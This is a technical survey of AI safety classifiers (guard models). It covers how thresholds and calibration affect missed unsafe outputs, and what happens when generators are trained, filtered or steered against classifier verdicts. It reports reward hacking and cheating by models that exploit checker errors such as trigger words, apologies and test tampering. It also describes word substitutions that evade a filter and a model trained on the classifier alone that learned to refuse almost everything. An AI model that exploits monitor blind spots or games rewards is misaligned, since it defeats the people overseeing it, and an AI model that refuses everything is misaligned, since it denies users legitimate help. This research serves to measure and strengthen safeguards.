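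The usual threshold of 0.5 is often a poor choice. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test built around South-East Asian languages and cultures, measured F1, which combines precision with the share of unsafe items caught. For two guard models, ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3, F1 peaked at a threshold of about 0.1, so many of the unsafe items they missed at 0.5 could be caught without losing too much precision. For a general-purpose model used as a guard, F1 hardly changed with the threshold, as one would expect if few of its scores lay in the middle.

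### Why errors gather near the threshold

If the score is calibrated, r(t) equals t, so the chance that an accepted output is unsafe rises with its score and approaches τ at the boundary. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier is wrong about almost half of the outputs just below it. Some of this uncertainty comes from the classifier's limitations, and some from cases on which careful people disagree.

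*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) looked at examples where language models acting as annotators disagreed most. Some disagreements were plain mistakes, such as marking a safe response as unsafe because the prompt was unsafe. Others came from gaps in the policy, which left unclear, for example, how to label a response that declines to give an answer but explains how to search for it. Annotators also applied different values to informational answers about sex. More training may remove the plain mistakes, but the other cases have no correct label until someone settles the policy.

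*Bielik Guard* (2026) describes a Polish-language classifier trained on the percentage of annotators who put a text in each harm category. Its developers regard 40–60% agreement as real ambiguity. For testing, they needed yes-or-no labels, so they counted a text as belonging to a category if at least 60% of annotators had put it there, and they counted a model score of 0.5 or more as a flag. If 55% of annotators put a text in a category and the model predicts 0.55, the test records a false positive even though the prediction was exactly right.

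The boundary also moves with the training data. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the Qwen team found that doubling the proportion of safe examples changed the classifier's verdict on some borderline cases from unsafe to safe. To find disputed examples, they split their data in two, trained a strict and a loose classifier on each half by varying the mix of safe and unsafe examples, and ran both on the other half. They labelled an example "controversial" when the two classifiers disagreed.

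Whether those controversial cases count as unsafe makes a large difference on some benchmarks. For the smallest Qwen3Guard model, treating them as safe raised F1 from 65.1 to 77.7 on ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, but lowered it from 90.8 to 76.9 on Aegis, another prompt benchmark, so no single setting suits both sets of labels. On the team's seven English benchmarks of model responses, however, the choice never changed F1 by more than 2.4 points. This suggests that much of the disagreement is about prompts, and that the choice matters less for a filter on outputs.

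Safe and unsafe text can share nearly all their vocabulary, which creates further borderline cases. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a prompt classifier whose training data pairs each harmful subcategory with benign examples on the same topic and in similar words, changing only the intent. The smaller of its two models still missed 9.5% of harmful prompts on average across seven benchmarks. The developers reviewed the remaining failures and concluded that most of the apparent misses were mistakes in the benchmark labels.

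Changes unrelated to safety can also alter verdicts. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, asked general-purpose language models to choose between option A (flag) and option B (do not flag). Across four models and three benchmarks, swapping the two letters reversed the main type of error in four of the twelve model-benchmark combinations, so that a model that had flagged too much now flagged too little, or the reverse. Rewording the instructions did this in only one combination.

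### Confident errors in practice

Few studies publish the scores of the unsafe outputs that a classifier missed, but several measure how many errors remain after a human reviews the half of the cases the classifier is least sure about. From these figures one can calculate the share of all errors that were in the more confident half. That share would be 50% if the classifier's confidence were unrelated to its accuracy.

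Hu ran this test on general-purpose models, and about half of the items were harmful. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) ran it on ResponseGuard, a dedicated guard for text and images.

| Classifier | Error rate, all items | Error rate, most confident half | Share of all errors in that half |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResponseGuard | 17.2% | 5.5% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.6% | 4.4% | 16% |
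| Gemma-2-9B | 17.3% | 8.4% | 24% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32.2% | 24.7% | 38% |

For the first three, at least three-quarters of the errors are among the less confident verdicts, which is closer to case A. OLMo's results are more worrying. These figures include both false alarms and misses, but about 85% of OLMo's errors are misses, since it passed 54% of the harmful items. Even if all its false alarms fell in the more confident half of its verdicts, at least a quarter of its misses would be there too.

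Strong classifiers also make confident errors. *SafeLens* (2026) describes a video filter whose fast first stage decides a case alone if its confidence is at least 90%. That stage decided 67.4% of the validation videos and was correct on 94.9% of them. Its errors, about 3.4% of all the validation videos, never reach the slower second stage. The Redwood story filter is an extreme example because both of its misses in the main test scored below its threshold of roughly 0.002.

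One likely cause is that classifiers learn to react to particular phrases. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, revealed prompts to several guard models a tenth at a time and recorded the score at each step. The scores often jumped from low to nearly certain when a short fragment such as "credit card details" appeared. In another test, they paired the same safe response with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one, and asked the models to judge only the response. The unsafe prompt raised the rate of unsafe verdicts by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard and 31 for WildGuard.

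These tests mostly exposed false alarms, but the same weakness can also cause misses. If a few words account for most of a high score, an unsafe text without them may score close to zero, even if it is only one substitution away from a flagged text. This may be why Redwood's contractors did so well with a tool that suggested word substitutions.

Lek and colleagues built a classifier, LLaDA-Guard, to depend less on such cues. It hides parts of the text and compares how well a language model reconstructs them when told that the text is safe and when told that it is unsafe. Its score rose more gradually as the prompts appeared, and changing the prompt raised its rate of unsafe verdicts on the safe responses by only 6 points.

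### How well calibrated guard models are

The standard measure of calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. Confidence here means the probability that the classifier gives its own verdict, so a score of 0.02 means 98% confidence that the output is safe. The researcher sorts the verdicts into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy of bin b − average confidence of bin b|

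where n_b is the number of verdicts in bin b and N is the total. An ECE of 10% means that confidence and accuracy differ by ten percentage points on average.

*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guard models on twelve benchmarks. The lowest average expected calibration error (ECE), which measures the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, was 14.4% for prompts and 11.4% for responses. Several models gave most of their verdicts with over 90% confidence. Calibration also depended on which model had written the responses. Llama Guard 2 had an ECE of 5.8% on responses from Qwen and 39.4% on responses from Zephyr.

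Newer results are somewhat better but still uneven. Lek and colleagues compared 13 guard models on seven benchmarks. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) of five of these models on three sets of responses and on PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that look dangerous.

| Guard model | SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | XSTest responses | PHTest | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
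| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 4.8% | 14.2% | 1.9% | 15.1% | 8.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 7.4% | 26.6% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 9.5% |
| WildGuard 7B | 6.0% | 12.7% | 2.1% | 23.8% | 10.9% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 20.9% | 21.1% | 6.0% | 13.4% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 11.4% | 12.0% | 3.2% | 23.5% | 13.8% |

All 13 models were better calibrated on the XSTest responses than on BeaverTails, which covers a much wider range of harms. A developer who tested only on XSTest would greatly overestimate how well calibrated the models are.

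A classifier can have a low ECE and still miss many unsafe outputs. If 1% of outputs are unsafe, a classifier that scores every output at 0.01 has an ECE of zero and misses all the unsafe ones. Hu found that, of the five models in the main ranking, OLMo had both the lowest ECE and the highest miss rate. Even a perfectly calibrated classifier can make confident misses. In case B, it would give the clearly safe group a score of 0.01, and 980 of those 98,000 outputs would still be unsafe. Lek and colleagues therefore also measured the share of all verdicts that were wrong with over 90% confidence. LLaDA-Guard did well on this measure, while Qwen3Guard did substantially worse, although it was better at ranking unsafe text above safe text.

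Calibration on a benchmark may not carry over to live traffic. Suppose a classifier is perfectly calibrated on a test in which half the items are unsafe. If only 5% of outputs in use are unsafe, and the classifier scores each kind of output as it did in the test, then an output that scores 0.5 has a 5% chance of being unsafe. *UniGuard* (2026) reports that an uncalibrated model's confidence also shifted with how a case was presented to the guard, such as by showing it an AI agent's actions or a custom policy. A threshold tuned on one type of presentation could therefore leave most cases in another for human review.

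### Recalibrating scores without changing their order

Developers can often repair calibration with temperature scaling, which takes little compute. They convert each score p to its log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), divide by a constant T and convert the result back to a probability. A T above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5. Hu fitted a separate T for each of six general-purpose models, with values from 2.7 to 9.0, and ECE fell by a factor of between 2.8 and 6.0. Scaling reduced ResponseGuard's ECE, which was already low, from 4.3% to 1.5%.

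Temperature scaling doesn't change the order of the scores, and at a threshold of 0.5 it doesn't change any verdict. With T = 9, a miss that scored 0.01 now scores 0.375, which makes it look borderline. Every safe output that scored 0.01 also moves to 0.375, so the filter would still have to block just as many safe outputs to catch the miss. That number is therefore the useful measure of how far a miss lies from the boundary.

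Lowering the threshold can catch some unsafe responses that a classifier scores low. On BeaverTails, Lek and colleagues measured how well each guard ranked unsafe responses above safe ones across all thresholds. ShieldGemma 2B scored 86.8 out of 100, nearly as high as Llama Guard 3 at 89.0. At a threshold of 0.5, however, ShieldGemma's F1 was 25.2, compared with 67.8 for Llama Guard 3. ShieldGemma must have scored many unsafe responses below 0.5 but above most of the safe ones, so a lower threshold would catch them.

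The opposite problem arises when almost no scores fall between the extremes. Na examined a guard model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and found that 99.8% of its scores were 0 or 1. Nearly all of its misses therefore have the same score as the safe outputs it accepts, so no threshold can separate them. When Na allowed the model to flag only 1% of safe items, it caught about a tenth as many unsafe ones as before.

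### The threshold-band argument

A score that is always close to the ideal one can cause errors only near the threshold. Suppose that for every output y, the learned score t(y) is within ε of some ideal score t*(y), and that both classifiers use the threshold τ. If they disagree about an output, one score is at or above τ and the other is below it, so t*(y) must lie between τ − ε and τ + ε. The probability of disagreement is therefore at most the probability that t*(y) falls in that band.

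For example, if 3% of unsafe outputs have ideal scores in the band, the learned classifier's β is within 3 percentage points of the ideal classifier's. A narrow band may contain very few unsafe outputs. ResponseGuard can rescore an answer after each sentence and interrupt it once the score reaches the threshold. When Na raised that threshold from 0.5 to 0.56, the share of harmful answers that ResponseGuard interrupted fell only from 95.0% to 94.3%.

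*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) applies the argument to a detector that learns only from safe examples. The detector converts a language model's internal activations on safe text into a long list of features and groups similar texts into clusters. It scores a new text by its distance from the centre of the nearest cluster, counting only the features that are most often active, and flags the text if the distance is too large. The ideal version is the same detector built with perfect knowledge of the safe data.

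The analysis assumes that a safe input's ideal score lies within any distance x of the threshold with probability at most L₀x. L₀ is large if many safe inputs have scores near the threshold. The analysis also allows for a probability η₀ that the learned detector assigns a safe input to the wrong cluster, which can make its score far off. With high probability, the learned and ideal detectors then disagree on at most a fraction η₀ + L₀ε of safe inputs. Part of ε comes from the limited sample and shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of safe examples.

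A corollary extends this to a mixture of safe and unsafe inputs. It needs matching constants for the unsafe ones, η₁ and L₁. If a share u of the inputs is unsafe, the overall error rates of the two detectors differ by at most

(1 − u)(η₀ + L₀ε) + u(η₁ + L₁ε)

The proof also covers misses separately: the two values of β differ by at most η₁ + L₁ε.

This bounds the distance from the ideal detector, which can itself make safety errors. The ideal detector flags text that is unusual compared with the safe examples, so it misses unsafe text that resembles them. Chen and colleagues point out that even perfect estimation need not bring the safety error to zero. They define the ideal threshold so that it flags a fixed share of safe inputs, and those false alarms remain however much data the developer collects.

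In tests on LLaMA3-8B, with a threshold that flagged 5% of safe responses, the detector caught 45.7% of unsafe ones. A simple classifier trained on both safe and unsafe examples from the same model caught 90.5%. The safe data came from a pool of about 206,000 examples, so a shortage of data probably explains little of the gap.

Defining t* as the true label, 1 for every unsafe output and 0 for every safe one, does not solve this problem. A single unsafe output with a learned score of 0.01 would force ε to at least 0.99, so the band would cover nearly the whole scale and the bound would be useless. The argument holds despite confident misses only if they are counted separately, as η₁ counts inputs assigned to the wrong cluster, and a developer with no unsafe examples cannot estimate η₁.

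## When the generator is trained on the classifier's verdicts

Training a generator on the classifier's verdicts changes which unsafe outputs it produces, usually by making the ones the classifier catches rarer. This can raise β substantially, so a rate measured before training may be much too low afterwards.

A developer can reward the generator for outputs that pass the classifier, edit a finished model to stop it producing what the classifier flags, or remove flagged items from the training data. In the idealised case, each method results in a generator that produces only outputs the classifier accepts.

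### How training changes β

Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for moving far from the original model. With that penalty, the ideal result of discouraging flags has a simple form. Each flagged output becomes less likely, relative to the accepted ones, by the same factor w, and the probabilities then rescale to add up to 1. Stronger training against flags means a smaller w. If s is the original probability of acceptance and Z = s + (1 − s)w, the new rates are

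β′ = β / (β + (1 − β)w)

u′ = u(β + (1 − β)w) / Z

and the chance of an unsafe delivery under refuse on flag is u′β′ = uβ/Z. For a prompt with the rates from the introductory table (u = 5%, β = 10%, α = 2%), this gives:

| Flagged outputs become | Unsafe before filtering | β | Flag rate | Unsafe deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rarer (no training) | 5.0% | 10% | 6.4% | 0.50% |
| 10 times rarer | 1.0% | 53% | 0.68% | 0.53% |
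| 100 times rarer | 0.58% | 92% | 0.07% | 0.53% |
| Impossible | 0.53% | 100% | 0% | 0.53% |

Training cuts the generator's unsafe rate before filtering almost tenfold, and the classifier now flags very few outputs, yet slightly more unsafe outputs reach users. A developer who multiplies the new unsafe rate of 0.58% by the β of 10% from before training gets 0.058%, about one-ninth of the true rate at which unsafe outputs reach users.

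In the last row, the generator draws only from outputs that the classifier accepts, just as unlimited resampling does. Training against flags can therefore remove the limit that refuse on flag places on the chance of an unsafe delivery. On the very risky prompt discussed earlier, that chance would rise from 2% to 73%.

Training a real network on one output also changes its other outputs. Discouraging a flagged answer tends to discourage similar answers that the classifier would have missed, which makes the result better than in this calculation. The result can also be worse, because the generator may learn to produce far more of a pattern that the classifier scores wrongly.

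### The argument for avoiding the boundary

When the reward is only for avoiding flags, an answer that barely passes gets the same reward as one that passes easily, so Ball and Haupt expect outputs to gather near the threshold. This does not happen in the idealised calculation above, where the relative frequencies of accepted outputs stay the same. Their argument works only if training changes outputs gradually, for instance by softening a flagged answer until it falls just below the threshold. That is plausible, but Ball and Haupt did not train any model on this reward, so they have not measured the effect.

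Their alternative of rewarding distance from the threshold, called Boundary Guidance, rests on a short theorem. Let U₀(t) be the average value of delivering an output with score t, and U₁(t) the average value of blocking it. The theorem assumes that

- U₁ never falls as the score rises,
- U₀ never rises as the score rises, and
- the threshold τ is optimal, so that U₀(τ) = U₁(τ).

Under these assumptions, if the system makes the better choice at each score, its value is lowest at τ. For a score t below τ, U₁(t) ≤ U₁(τ) = U₀(τ) ≤ U₀(t), so delivering is the right choice and is worth at least as much as at the threshold. Above τ the inequalities reverse, so blocking is the right choice and is again worth at least as much as at the threshold. Ball and Haupt give three conditions that guarantee the first assumption: a higher score must mean a higher chance that the output is unsafe, blocking must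 be at least as valuable for unsafe outputs as for safe ones, and the value of blocking either kind must not fall as the score rises.

The assumption about the threshold is strong, because Ball and Haupt's 0.5 is optimal only if an unsafe delivery does exactly as much harm as a safe one does good. With the values used earlier (1 for a safe delivery, −c for an unsafe one, 0 for a refusal) and a calibrated score t, delivery has an expected value of 1 − (1 + c)t. The best threshold is therefore 1/(1 + c), which equals 0.5 only when c = 1. With c = 100, it is about 0.01. Blocking is worth 0 at every score, so turning a borderline answer into a blatantly unsafe one gains nothing.

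The theorem also assumes a fixed generator. U₀ and U₁ are averages over its current outputs, and training can change how many of the outputs that score 0.01 are unsafe.

### What Boundary Guidance achieved

The full reward is

h + |t − 0.5|

where h, which Ball and Haupt write as u, is a helpfulness score from a separate reward model. The second term is 0 at the threshold and 0.5 at either extreme. It pays as much for a clearly unsafe answer as for a clearly safe one, so any preference between them has to come from h.

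Ball and Haupt trained three Qwen2.5 models and one Gemma 2 model, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They used 7,880 prompts: 4,000 jailbreak attempts (prompts written to get round a model's safety training), 3,000 ordinary instructions and 880 harmful questions. Llama Guard 2 supplied t. They capped answers at 96 tokens, roughly 70 words, during training. GPT-4.1 then rated each system's filtered output from 0 to 3 for harmfulness and from 1 to 4 for helpfulness. The table gives average harmfulness under different rewards.

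| Model | Before training | Full reward | Classifier term only | Helpfulness term only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

With the full reward, harmfulness fell for every model, and helpfulness changed by between −0.05 and +0.13. It is less clear how much the boundary term contributed to these changes. For Qwen2.5-7B, the full reward reduced harmfulness from 0.19 to 0.04, but training on helpfulness alone reduced it to 0.03, probably because the reward model had already learned to score harmless answers higher. The boundary term made a large difference only for Gemma.

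The results also come from a single training run per setting. When the classifier-only training of Qwen2.5-7B was repeated with PPO, another reinforcement learning algorithm, harmfulness fell only to 0.16, and the change was not statistically significant. When Gemini 2.5 Flash replaced GPT-4.1 as the judge of the classifier-only models, harmfulness still fell for all four, but helpfulness improved only for the largest.

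The near-perfect 0.01 for the smallest model is misleading because the model, trained on the classifier term alone, learned to refuse almost everything. Its helpfulness on ordinary instructions dropped from 3.14 to 1.24. Refusals are easy for the classifier to score as clearly safe, so they earn nearly the maximum reward whatever the question.

Weaker classifiers had a similar effect on Qwen2.5-7B. Helpfulness fell from 2.99 to 2.10 with ShieldGemma 2B as the guard, and from 3.02 to 2.71 with the 125-million-parameter Granite Guardian. Harmfulness dropped by more than it had with Llama Guard 2, but it started much higher and ended at 0.11 with ShieldGemma and 0.14 with Granite Guardian, compared with 0.03 with Llama Guard 2.

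In one unsuccessful variant, Ball and Haupt took prompts that a classifier rated unsafe and rewarded answers that scored as more unsafe, expecting the filter to catch them more easily. The filter blocked 305 answers from the 14B model, up from 33, but harmfulness nearly doubled, from 0.14 to 0.27, because the training had raised u and the filter still missed some of the extra unsafe answers. In one of these, the model gave tips for cheating in a maths exam.

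Boundary Guidance pushed scores to the extremes. On jailbreak prompts, the share of Qwen2.5-7B's answers scoring below 0.1 or above 0.9 rose from 87% to 97%. This doesn't show that the extreme scores are correct. A harmful answer that the classifier wrongly scores at 0.01 receives 0.49 of the available 0.5, and may also receive a high h because it answers the question. Ball and Haupt acknowledge that their method could produce more of the harms that the classifier confidently misses. The fall in judged harmfulness suggests that this wasn't a large problem in their tests, at least for harms that GPT-4.1 recognises.

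### Errors that a generator can learn to exploit

Much more evidence about training on imperfect verdicts comes from mathematics and programming, where an automatic checker rewards correct answers. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies and concluded that the kind of error matters more than the error rate.

Purely random errors do little damage. If a safe output earns the reward with probability 1 − α and an unsafe one with probability β, the average advantage of being safe is 1 − α − β, which is Youden's index J. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) predicts that noise mainly slows learning as long as J is positive, and that wrong answers take over once J is negative. Its experiments on programming tasks with artificial noise showed the same switch at zero. The classifier in the introductory table, with J = 0.88, would be well above zero.

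A safety classifier gives the same output the same score every time, so its errors are repeatable. If the harmful outputs it misses share a feature, such as a phrase or a format, the generator can learn to produce that feature. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which the checker wrongly rewarded any answer containing the word "python". Accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. Models did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. In another study Gupta and Joshi cite, 94% of a model's answers shrank to the words "Thought Process:", which its judge tended to accept.

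*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a reward model had accidentally learned to score apologies highly. The generator apologised more and more until training collapsed. Some safety classifiers may have the same weakness, since apologies are so common in refusals. One of the harmful answers that passed the filter in Ball and Haupt's failed variant began with an apology for the information that followed, though a single example can't show that the apology was the reason it passed.

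Direct measurements of β during training are scarce. One checker in Gupta and Joshi's survey rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak generator but only 17% from a strong one, so the equivalent of β was 32% for the weak generator and 83% for the strong one. These figures compare two generators, not stages of one training run. The closest evidence from inside training concerns a weak judge that marked medical answers against a list of criteria. As training went on, the share of newly credited criteria that it had credited wrongly grew from 39% to 65%. A stronger judge showed no such trend. One set of programming tests accepted some wrong solutions, but these wrong acceptances did not increase over 800 training steps, so a rise in β isn't inevitable.

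Rewarding helpfulness can make unsafe outputs more likely even if the generator never learns to fool the classifier. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studies a system that generates many candidates, discards those the classifier flags and delivers the one that a reward model scores as most helpful. If the unsafe answers that the classifier missed score higher than the safe ones, generating more candidates makes the system more likely to deliver an unsafe answer. In the paper's simplest example, 1% of candidates are unsafe but accepted, and these get the highest reward. The chance of delivering one is 63% with 100 candidates and 99% with 500.

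Their bound on this effect holds for any way of choosing among accepted outputs, so it also covers a trained generator behind a filter. Let κ be the unsafe share after filtering with the original generator, and q the share after optimisation. Then

|q − κ| ≤ √((C − 1)κ(1 − κ))

where C measures how far the delivered outputs have shifted. It is the average, over what the system now delivers, of how many times likelier each output has become. With κ = 0.53%, as in the introductory table, and C = 2, the unsafe share could reach 7.8%, almost fifteen times the original. Even C = 1.1 allows 2.8%. Keeping the trained generator close to the original therefore limits the damage, but it can't bring the unsafe share reliably below κ, because the original misses are still there.

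Updating the classifier during training helps only partly. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) summarises earlier work in which retraining reward models on fresh human feedback slowed the divergence between measured and true reward, though each round helped less than the last. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers retrained a judge on the triggers they had found. The average number of wrong acceptances during training fell from 655 to 42, but a fresh search found new triggers that worked 9–31% of the time. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the generator's own outputs at the start and end of training.

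### Editing a model to remove flagged outputs

When developers release a model's weights, anyone who downloads them can switch off a separate filter. Partly for this reason, Kong and Chaudhuri (2022) sought to build the restriction into the model itself. *Data Redaction from Pre-trained GANs* describes this early attempt. A GAN, or generative adversarial network, trains an image generator against a second network, the discriminator, which tries to tell generated images from real ones. Kong and Chaudhuri continued this training but also made the discriminator treat unwanted images as fake.

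They let the developer define the unwanted images with a classifier and a threshold, and they prove that the ideal edited generator reproduces the original data without the images in that set. As in the earlier proof about filters, the set removed is F, not U, so unsafe images outside F remain. Their share of the output rises from uβ to uβ/s, because the shares of the remaining images must still add up to one.

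The experiments used harmless stand-ins such as handwritten zeros. After eight passes through the training data, the classifier-guided edit cut the share of generated digits labelled as zeros from 11% to about 0.005%. For small photographs of aeroplanes, 30 passes cut the share from 13% to 1.2%. The same label classifier guided the edit and measured the results, so a badly drawn zero that it read as a six would have counted as a success. Kong and Chaudhuri note that if the discriminator stays fixed while the generator continues to train, the procedure can produce realistic images that fool the classifier. They suggest using this to find such images deliberately.

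In their later paper on text-to-image and speech models, *Data Redaction from Conditional Generative Models*, Kong and Chaudhuri (2023) apply the classifier to prompts instead of outputs. They edit the part of the model that processes the prompt, so that an unwanted prompt has the same effect as a harmless substitute. This misses any unwanted prompt that the developer's list or classifier leaves out. It also doesn't prevent unsafe outputs from innocent prompts. In their example, the prompt "a day in the park" might very occasionally produce a violent image.

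### Filtering the training data

A model can generate unsafe items even if they were all removed from its training data. Kong and Chaudhuri's 2022 paper illustrates this with a bell curve. If you delete every data point more than 1.5 standard deviations from the centre and fit a new bell curve to the rest, the new curve still extends into the deleted region. With plenty of data, about 4% of the new curve's samples land there, compared with 13% for the original.

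The classifier's misses add to this. If a share u of the training items is unsafe before filtering, a share uβ/s is still unsafe afterwards. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) measured how much such leftovers affect image generation. They trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter image model from scratch on datasets that varied in size and in their share of unsafe images. The classifier LlavaGuard had flagged 96,000 of the 7.94 million original images, or 1.2%. The team removed these images, left them in, or duplicated them to reach higher shares. Each model generated 10,000 images, 90% of them from prompts meant to elicit unsafe content, and LlavaGuard judged the results.

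| Training images | Flagged share of training images | Unsafe share of outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 7.8 million | 0% | 16.6% |
| 7.9 million | 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 8.2 million | 5% | 25.5% |
| 8.6 million | 9.6% | 26.4% |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 21.5% |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 26.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 23.5% |

On the 1,000 safe prompts, every model produced about 1% unsafe images, so ordinary use would not have revealed the difference. The proportion of unsafe training images mattered more than their number. The same 96,000 flagged images led to 20.6% unsafe outputs when mixed into 7.9 million images and 26.2% when mixed into one million. In a separate run with 0.6% flagged images, doubling the length of training barely changed the unsafe rate, from 18.4% to 18.8%.

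The rate of unsafe outputs rises fastest when the unsafe share of the training data is small, so the few unsafe images that a filter misses have a disproportionate effect. Suppose a classifier removes about three-quarters of the unsafe images from a collection that is 5% unsafe. Roughly 1.2% of what remains is unsafe, and by these results the output rate falls from 25.5% to 20.6%. Removing every unsafe image would have lowered it to 16.6%, so catching about three-quarters of them achieves only 55% of the possible reduction.

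The kind of image the classifier misses also matters. Weapons made up 37.5% of the flagged images but accounted for only 0.8 points of the 4-point rise between the 0% and 1.2% models. Nudity made up 27.9% and accounted for 1.8 points. A single β for the whole data filter doesn't show this difference.

Three other safety classifiers gave very different unsafe rates for the same outputs. For the model trained on no flagged images, the four estimates ranged from 9.2% to 19.3%. But all four classifiers rated that model the safest of the full-size models, with higher unsafe rates when 1.2% of the training images were flagged and higher still at 5%. The ranking is therefore much better established than any particular percentage.

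The remaining 16.6% might come from unsafe images that LlavaGuard had missed. To test this, Friedrich and colleagues ran the other three classifiers on the supposedly clean collection, and 1.0% of its images were flagged by at least two of them. The team then kept only images that all four classifiers accepted, discarding 14.7% of the collection, and retrained the model. The unsafe rate fell only to 13.6%. They conclude that missed images cannot explain most of the remainder, and that the model can assemble unsafe scenes from individually harmless elements.

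The broad conclusion seems right, but the size of the missed-image effect is uncertain. Five training runs on the LlavaGuard-filtered data, differing only in their random starting point, gave average rates from 14.5% to 19.3%, so part of the 3-point fall could be chance. LlavaGuard also both filtered the images and judged the outputs in this test. If it fails to recognise some kind of unsafe image, the model can learn that kind from the data and produce it without raising the measured rate. The same problem arises in deployment when one classifier filters both the training data and the outputs, because any unsafe items left in the training data are examples of what the output filter misses.

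Later training can undo much of the benefit. Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned the cleanest model on a few thousand attractive images that all four classifiers had labelled safe, and its unsafe rate rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. They suspect that better image quality makes unsafe scenes more recognisable. A developer who measures u and β before this last stage would be measuring a different generator from the one users get.

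### Missed passages in text

A text classifier's measured accuracy can be a poor guide to how well it filters training data. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to keep medical knowledge out of language models, as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. They compared a classifier that removed whole documents with one that removed individual tokens (words or parts of words). The document classifier had the higher F1 on its own test, 0.941 against 0.894, but the token classifier was a far more effective filter. The largest model trained with token filtering did only as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

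The document classifier can label a page correctly and still let medical text through, because a page about something else may contain a few medical sentences. Those sentences don't count as misses when the classifier is tested, but the model still learns from them. Rathi and Radford found that filtering is very sensitive to labelling errors in general. They could still make a weak classifier useful by lowering its threshold to remove much more text, provided they had enough computing power for training.

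*DETER* (2026) uses the classifier's selections twice, removing some documents from ordinary training and training the model against the highest-scoring ones. A document the classifier misses therefore stays in the ordinary training data and is left out of the data the model trains against. The DETER experiments did not vary the classifier's quality, so how much harm this double error does is unknown.

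### Retraining on outputs that passed

Developers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote, after a classifier or checker has removed the examples it judges bad. In the idealised case, one round gives a generator whose unsafe share is uβ/s, and further rounds with the same classifier leave that share unchanged, because the classifier already accepts everything in the new data. In practice, each round also adds estimation errors, which can make the generator's outputs drift. The classifier can remove outputs that drift into the set it flags, but it can't correct a drift towards unsafe outputs that it misses.

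*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analyses this cycle for linear regression, a much simpler kind of model, with a possibly biased verifier. A round of retraining can help or harm, depending on the amount of synthetic data, the verifier's bias and how strictly it filters.

Even a small share of bad examples left in the training data can lead a model to cheat later. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which six language models first learned from worked solutions, 1.2% of which cheated by tampering with the tests. During reinforcement learning, two of the six models began to cheat within 100 steps, and their true performance collapsed. The other four cheated little or not at all. Selecting the worked solutions by whether they solved the task rather than whether they passed the tests removed the inherited cheating.

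## When the classifier steers the sampling process

A system can use the classifier to steer the generator away from flagged outputs during generation, rather than discard them afterward. This avoids repeated attempts, which can run to dozens per delivered output on a very risky prompt. But even perfect steering does not prevent harmful outputs that the classifier misses, and the shortcuts that make steering computationally practical add errors of their own.

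### What perfect steering would deliver

Most steering methods for images work on diffusion models. A diffusion model uses a network called a denoiser, which learns to estimate the clean image behind one mixed with random noise. The ideal estimate is the average of all the clean images that could lie behind the noise, weighted by how likely each one is. At each step of generation, the sampler computes the denoiser's estimate and moves the noisy image a little way towards it. The early steps settle the overall layout, and the later ones fill in detail.

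Let p(y) be the probability that the generator produces output y. The safe distribution gives unsafe outputs a probability of zero and keeps the proportions among the safe ones:

p_safe(y) = (1 − z(y)) p(y) / (1 − u)

Here z is the indicator function of the true unsafe set, and dividing by 1 − u makes the probabilities add up to 1 again. A system that has a classifier instead of z can only target the distribution that assigns p(y)/s to outputs the classifier accepts and zero to the rest, where s is the probability that the classifier accepts an output.

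Unlimited resampling produces exactly that distribution, because the earlier geometric series gives p(y)/s for a single accepted output y. An exact steering method that uses the same classifier therefore has the same unsafe share, uβ/s, and the same high risk on very risky prompts. The classifier would flag none of the steered outputs if it were run on them again.

### The safe denoiser

*Training-Free Safe Denoisers for Safe Use of Diffusion Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for exact steering. The formula divides all possible images into safe and unsafe ones and gives the estimate the denoiser would make if only the safe ones existed.

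Let x be the noisy image at some step, and q the probability that the clean image behind it is unsafe. The ordinary estimate D(x) mixes two averages, one over the safe images that could lie behind x and one over the unsafe images:

D(x) = (1 − q) D_safe(x) + q D_unsafe(x)

Solving for the safe average gives

D_safe(x) = D(x) + ω(x) × (D(x) − D_unsafe(x)), with ω(x) = q / (1 − q)

The weight ω, which Kim and colleagues write as β*, is the odds that the image behind the noise is unsafe. The correction pushes the estimate away from the average unsafe image, more strongly as those odds rise.

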